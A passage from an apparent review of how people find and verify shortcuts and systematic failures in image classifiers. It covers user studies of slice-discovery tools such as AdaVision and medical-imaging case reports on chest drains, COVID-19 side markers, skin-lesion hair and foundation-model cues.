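Johnson and colleagues found that hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot were no more likely to be correct when their descriptions fitted most of the photographs. Developers of slice discovery tools have often treated this kind of coherence as a sign that the tool has found a real weakness. The number of photographs that fitted a description had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two tools.

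With about 85 hypotheses, these figures can't rule out a modest correlation of up to about 0.3. But a person who finds an obvious theme in a group can't treat it as confirmation, because of the selection effect described earlier.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an ImageNet classifier. The caption for one group of its mistakes, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", is easy to understand and picture, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new photographs that matched it.

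People also disagreed about what the groups showed. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one of broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. The test for equivalence was lenient, because a pair of descriptions passed if either of two annotators thought they were equivalent. Both annotators thought so for 26 of the 120 pairs, so if both had to agree, at most eight groups (20%) could have had three equivalent descriptions.

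All the participants were students, and the study used everyday photographs, which require no special knowledge. Johnson and colleagues expect that clinicians or content moderators might read slices from their own fields differently. An expert may recognise a pattern that a student would miss, but the study can't show whether experts would agree or be right more often.

### AdaVision: testing while searching

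Several participants wanted to see more photographs than the 20 on the screen, and one wanted to retrieve others to check a description. AdaVision, the tool that Gao and colleagues built, works this way from the start:

1. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from a public collection of 5 billion.
2. The target model processes the images, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.
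3. AdaVision searches again for images that resemble both the description and the failures so far. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks put likely failures first.
4. When the user wants a new idea, the language model GPT-3 suggests descriptions, using the ones with the most failures as examples.

For the third step, AdaVision blends the embedding of the description, q_text, with an average of up to three marked images, q_image:

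q = [sin((1 − λ)α) · q_image + sin(λα) · q_text] / sin α,

where α is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the search uses only the words, and at λ = 0 only the earlier images.

Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried AdaVision on an image classifier, a commercial object detector from Google or a captioning model. Each did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes, one with the full tool and one with a plain text search that also showed the model's outputs. A description counted as a "bug" if the user collected at least eight or ten failures under it, depending on the task. With the full tool, 28 people found at least one bug and 12 found two or more. With the plain search, 16 found at least one and one person found two or more.

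Some of the bugs look like shortcuts. The classifier associated kitchen countertops with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons, and named microwaves and cauldrons that were not in the picture. Other bugs were simply failures on hard images, such as stop signs partly covered by snow.

Ten failures don't establish a high failure rate, especially when the tool steers towards failures. Gao and colleagues therefore tested 30 descriptions from AdaVision and 30 captions from each of two versions of Domino on new images. They labelled 50 matching images per description, excluding any that users had already seen. The table shows average failure rates for two classifiers across six kinds of object.

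| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, phrases from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, phrases from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The Domino figures exclude captions that made no sense or did not mention the object. These were 62% of the captions from templates and 33% of those from the captioning model. AdaVision users looked for bugs only in ViT-H/14, but their descriptions also caused many failures in ResNet-50.

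This comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and ViT-H/14 was wrong on only about six of them for each object, too few to form five meaningful slices. A program also wrote Domino's captions, whereas Johnson and colleagues had people describe its groups. Other choices favored AdaVision. Gao and colleagues kept the five AdaVision descriptions with the most failures for each object, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six objects. The new images came from the same collection used in the search, but ViT-H/14 also failed on 23.3% of Google Images photographs that matched the same descriptions, so the weaknesses were not limited to that collection.

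### Satisfied users and unchecked claims

Other user studies asked people for their opinions of a tool but didn't test whether their conclusions were correct. Singla and colleagues gave Barlow's decision trees to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft and asked them to imagine preparing a classifier for release. Each person examined two sets of images, described the features that separated errors from correct answers, judged whether each feature was spurious and proposed a remedy. The researchers had picked the first set from classes whose features were easy to describe. All 14 could describe the features of at least one set, and ten could do so for both.

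The participants reported several surprising shortcuts. One thought that the classifier used hair to recognise seat belts, and another that it recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or on clean backgrounds. Their most common remedy was to collect more data, and they were enthusiastic about Barlow. But nobody tested their claims on new images, although the seat belt claim is at least plausible given what Singla and Feizi's survey found for that class.

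A study of HiBug2 by Chen and colleagues had the same limitation. All four practitioners preferred HiBug2 to an earlier version on coherence, coverage, usefulness and overall experience. In a study of *Divisi* (2025), an interactive tool for exploring subgroups, 13 data scientists thought aloud as they worked. They particularly valued finding variables they had not expected to matter, which are good leads but need as much checking as any others.

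Developers often skip that check. For *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven computer vision engineers and found that they seldom tested their explanations of model errors and usually went straight to changing the model, the data or the performance measure. One reason was the work involved. One engineer described spending an hour or two picking out suitable images by hand. Newer tools try to make testing faster. VibE retrieves images that match a typed concept and compares the model's performance on them with its performance on other groups, and *VISLIX* (2025) lets experts test an idea about a slice with a text query before deciding whether to keep it.

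### Using a description of a failure

Even an accurate description helps only if people can tell which inputs it covers. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) tested this with 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends. Participants said whether they would trust GPT-3.5 to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

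Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting where the model would fail. Some of the gain could come from practice, because the study had no comparison group that repeated the questions without the lesson. Participants got worse on four subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not clearly fit those questions.

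The descriptions came from a tool that clusters embeddings, and Stringham and colleagues found that such descriptions can be vague. They took subjects and skills on which language models were known to do badly, and had another model rate from 1 to 5 how well each tool's descriptions matched them. The clustering tool never averaged more than 3.25, and a description that scores 3 often omits something important and can mislead. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common did better in five of seven comparisons.

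### Looking for counterexamples

One of the engineers interviewed for *VibE* was studying a food detector that did badly on certain burgers. All the difficult photographs also showed other food, such as bread and fries, so the engineer could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because errors on them would be consistent with every explanation.

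A better test is to collect photographs of burgers with fries only, with bread only, with both and with neither, choosing them without looking at the detector's predictions. If accuracy drops whenever fries are present and stays normal with bread alone, the fries are the most likely cause. If accuracy is just as low for burgers with neither, both explanations are wrong. Editing the fries out of the same photographs would give stronger evidence.

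Most search tools make this kind of test less likely because they retrieve whatever most resembles the examples that prompted the idea. AdaVision does this deliberately to find more failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also retrieve counter-evidence, such as snowy stop signs that the detector recognises correctly. An AI agent that had learned to look for such cases could do some of this work. Jhaveri and colleagues trained language models to imitate the less biased behaviour that their instructions had produced in the number game, and the improvement carried over to a different reasoning test.

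When people describe a slice differently, their descriptions can also give a team alternative hypotheses to test. The results of Johnson and colleagues suggest that three team members who describe the same slice separately will give at least two different descriptions about three quarters of the time. The team can then collect photographs that fit one description but not the other and see which ones the model gets wrong.

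## Case reports from medical imaging: who noticed the shortcut, and how

The designer of a test with planted faults knows from the start what they are, but a real shortcut goes unnoticed until someone becomes suspicious. Several well-documented cases from medical imaging give some idea of how that suspicion arises.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The chest-drain example comes from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released in 2017. A program had labelled the images by searching radiologists' reports for keywords. *CheXNet* (2017) reported an AUROC of 0.89 for collapsed lungs on this collection.

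The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner noticed the chest drains by looking at the images. About 80% of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs showed a drain, and often the lung in these images no longer looked collapsed. Oakden-Rayner questioned whether a model could learn anything from such labels except what chest drains look like. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) reprints the review that reported these findings. It was first submitted to a journal in January 2019, when the images had been public for up to two years.

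Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe the next step, an audit of a network that reproduced CheXNet. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and saw that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which test X-rays showed a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall.

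Wrong labels may explain part of this gap. In the review, only 60% of the drain-free X-rays labelled as collapsed lungs showed one, though this figure may come from as few as ten images. If 40% of these X-rays are healthy, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.80 on that group (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). The 0.94 is harder to explain without a shortcut, because the network did best on a group in which the collapse was often no longer visible. Painting out the drains would have tested for the shortcut more directly.

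Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups:

- **Listing subgroups in advance.** A radiologist labelled types of hip fracture in the test set of another network, which detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This finds only the subgroups someone thinks of, and a new treatment can make the list out of date.
- **Auditing errors by hand.** This needs no list, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern and may overlook a rare one.
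- **Clustering.** The researchers divided the network's embeddings of collapsed lungs into two to five clusters and compared large clusters with different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On bone X-rays the same method hardly separated images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

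The clustering result suggests that a program could have pointed a radiologist to the drains. But the researchers already knew about the drains when they ran the clustering, so the result does not show that anyone would have recognised the pattern from the clusters alone.

### COVID-19 radiographs

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, became suspicious because other researchers had trained many models on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays without COVID-19 from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

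To reproduce this, they combined 408 COVID-19 images, taken mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with the NIH collection. They built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 others. Models trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish data. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, even though their training images came from a single region.

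A drop in performance on outside data can have other causes. For example, images chosen for publication may show clearer signs of disease than ordinary ones. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test counting only Spanish patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. Using simpler models did not reduce it either.

They then looked for the cues. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They also highlighted arrows and the image edges. The researchers also trained a pair of generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, with a penalty if converting an image there and back failed to restore it. The generators changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also often changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders. These changes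 show how the positive and negative images differ, but a given classifier may not use every difference.

Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays by hand. In one pair of images, swapping the side markers multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by about 280 in the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the published p-values, only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These factors come from single images and are not average effects, but they leave little doubt that the models responded to the markers and the patient's position.

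DeGrave and colleagues also warn against relying on outside data alone. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the view of the X-ray at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is related to the diagnosis in both places, a model can use it as a shortcut without any drop in accuracy. (The experiment by Xing and colleagues, which switched the view of an X-ray, tested for one such cue.)

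The first of these COVID-19 models appeared in March 2020, about six months before the critique. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later searched COVID-19 datasets automatically, using "detectives", networks that are each trained to predict the diagnosis from one property of the image. Sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A detective can show that a shortcut is available in the data, but only for a property that someone has thought to test.

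### Dermatologists and generated skin images

In the third case, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They first used a generator to produce counterfactual versions of skin photographs, and dermatologists then interpreted the differences. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

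The classifiers relied on both medically sound and doubtful cues. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that a classifier had wrongly learned to associate hairy skin with melanoma.

Nobody had to suspect hair beforehand. The dermatologists identified what had changed and judged whether it mattered medically. A layperson could notice extra hair, but might not know whether a change in a lesion's pigment was a legitimate sign of cancer. A separate edit that changed only the hair would be stronger evidence.

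### A shortcut inherited from a foundation model

Developers often build medical classifiers on a foundation model, a general network that has learned to turn images into embeddings without diagnostic labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* whether such a network can contain a shortcut before anyone adapts it to a task.

They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology images and their captions, and trained a simple COVID-19 classifier on its embeddings. The data again combined NIH X-rays with the public collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used, but this time the second source included some negative images. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall and 75.2% on the second source, where it wrongly classified 40% of the X-rays without COVID-19 as positive. That source had only 25 negative test images,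 so the 40% is about ten X-rays, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

To see what PubMedCLIP itself responded to, they used BiLRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that explains why two images have similar embeddings. The similarity is the dot product of the embeddings, and BiLRP divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image:

BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′)),

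where Φ_k is the k-th number in the embedding and ⊗ multiplies every score for the first image by every score for the second. Suppose the embedding has a single number. In the first X-ray, printed text contributes 3 to it and the lungs contribute 1. In the second, the text contributes 2 and the lungs 1. The similarity is 4 × 3 = 12, of which the two pieces of text together account for 3 × 2 = 6, and the two pairs of lungs for only 1.

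In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues show, BiLRP traced most of the similarity to text-like annotations, without needing information about where the images came from. DeGrave and colleagues had already found that annotations in this collection could mislead a classifier. Kauffmann and colleagues added that the foundation model itself emphasised these annotations and could pass that emphasis on to any classifier built on its embeddings.

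Kauffmann and colleagues found similar problems in general-purpose models. CLIP rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner, a cue that Anders and colleagues had found in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which are trained to match different crops of the same photograph, responded to the people in fishing pictures and hardly to the fish. To test these cues, the team pasted the logo onto every truck picture and, in a separate test, kept only fish pictures that showed people.

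| Model | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on all | Fish: original | Fish: people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2% | 85.0% | — | — |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Removing the features that responded most to text from an early layer of CLIP almost eliminated the logo's effect. This supports the explanation and suggests that developers could correct the fault once in the foundation model instead of separately in every classifier.

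One of their examples, from factory inspection, involved a cue that a person would be unlikely to suspect. A simple detector of manufacturing defects compared each new image with images of good products. Its relevance scores fell mostly on the defects, but some fell on the background. The researchers separated the scores by level of detail and traced the background scores to very fine detail that was irrelevant to the defects. When they replaced the program that shrank the images with a better one that smoothed out this detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved.

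### Chest drains in 2026

Chest drains have since become a test case for new tools. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to review the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a chest X-ray model. For each feature, an agent sees the five training images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. The agent then rates the feature from 0 (genuine evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious, such as a medical device).

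The agents are told in their instructions that every collapsed lung in the training data has a drain and that the classifier can use the drain as a shortcut. This setup can test whether an agent recognises a drain feature, but not whether it would have suspected drains without being told. The agents replace people in inspecting features, but the idea to look for drains still comes from a radiologist's observation several years earlier.

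### Who noticed first

| Cue | First sign | Main confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drains | A radiologist looked at the images | Results with and without a drain |
| Markers and position in COVID-19 X-rays | Researchers examined how others had built their data | Outside data, then edited X-rays |
| Hair in skin photographs | Generated images, interpreted by dermatologists | Changes in the prediction |
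| Text in PubMedCLIP | Earlier work on the same X-rays | Explanations of similarity, and false alarms by source |
| Logos in CLIP | Earlier work on ImageNet | Logo pasted onto every image |
| Fine detail in factory images | Relevance scores | A different resizing program |

In four of these six examples, human suspicion or an earlier discovery came before the tool, though only the drain example began with a medical specialist looking at images. Tools seem to have come first in the hair and fine-detail examples. Outside medicine, heatmaps also revealed the horse tags, and neural PCA found many ImageNet shortcuts that nobody had named in advance.

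The strongest evidence came from an intervention for the COVID-19 markers, the logos and the fine detail, and from counterfactual images for the hair. Outside data played a large part only in the COVID-19 case, where it showed that something was wrong but could not identify the cue. These published examples are too few to show which method usually works first, and papers often present an investigation in a tidier order than it happened.

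### Shortcuts that nobody reported

Case reports cannot show how many shortcuts people missed. These reports also omit how many models researchers examined without finding anything, so they cannot provide even a success rate for the searches.

The examples also overlap. The NIH collection appears in the drain case and both COVID-19 investigations, and the same set of COVID-19 images appears twice. Outsiders could examine these images because they were public. Hospitals and companies also train models on private data, which a radiologist from another institution cannot check for shortcuts such as drains.

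Many of the reported cues are things a person can see and name, such as a tube, a letter or hair. Others leave no obvious trace in the picture or the patient's record. The usual way to look for systematic failures in medicine is to compare groups defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that this misses unrecorded differences in the image signal. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have. ModelAuditor can test a few such image properties, including compression, but only those in its catalogue.
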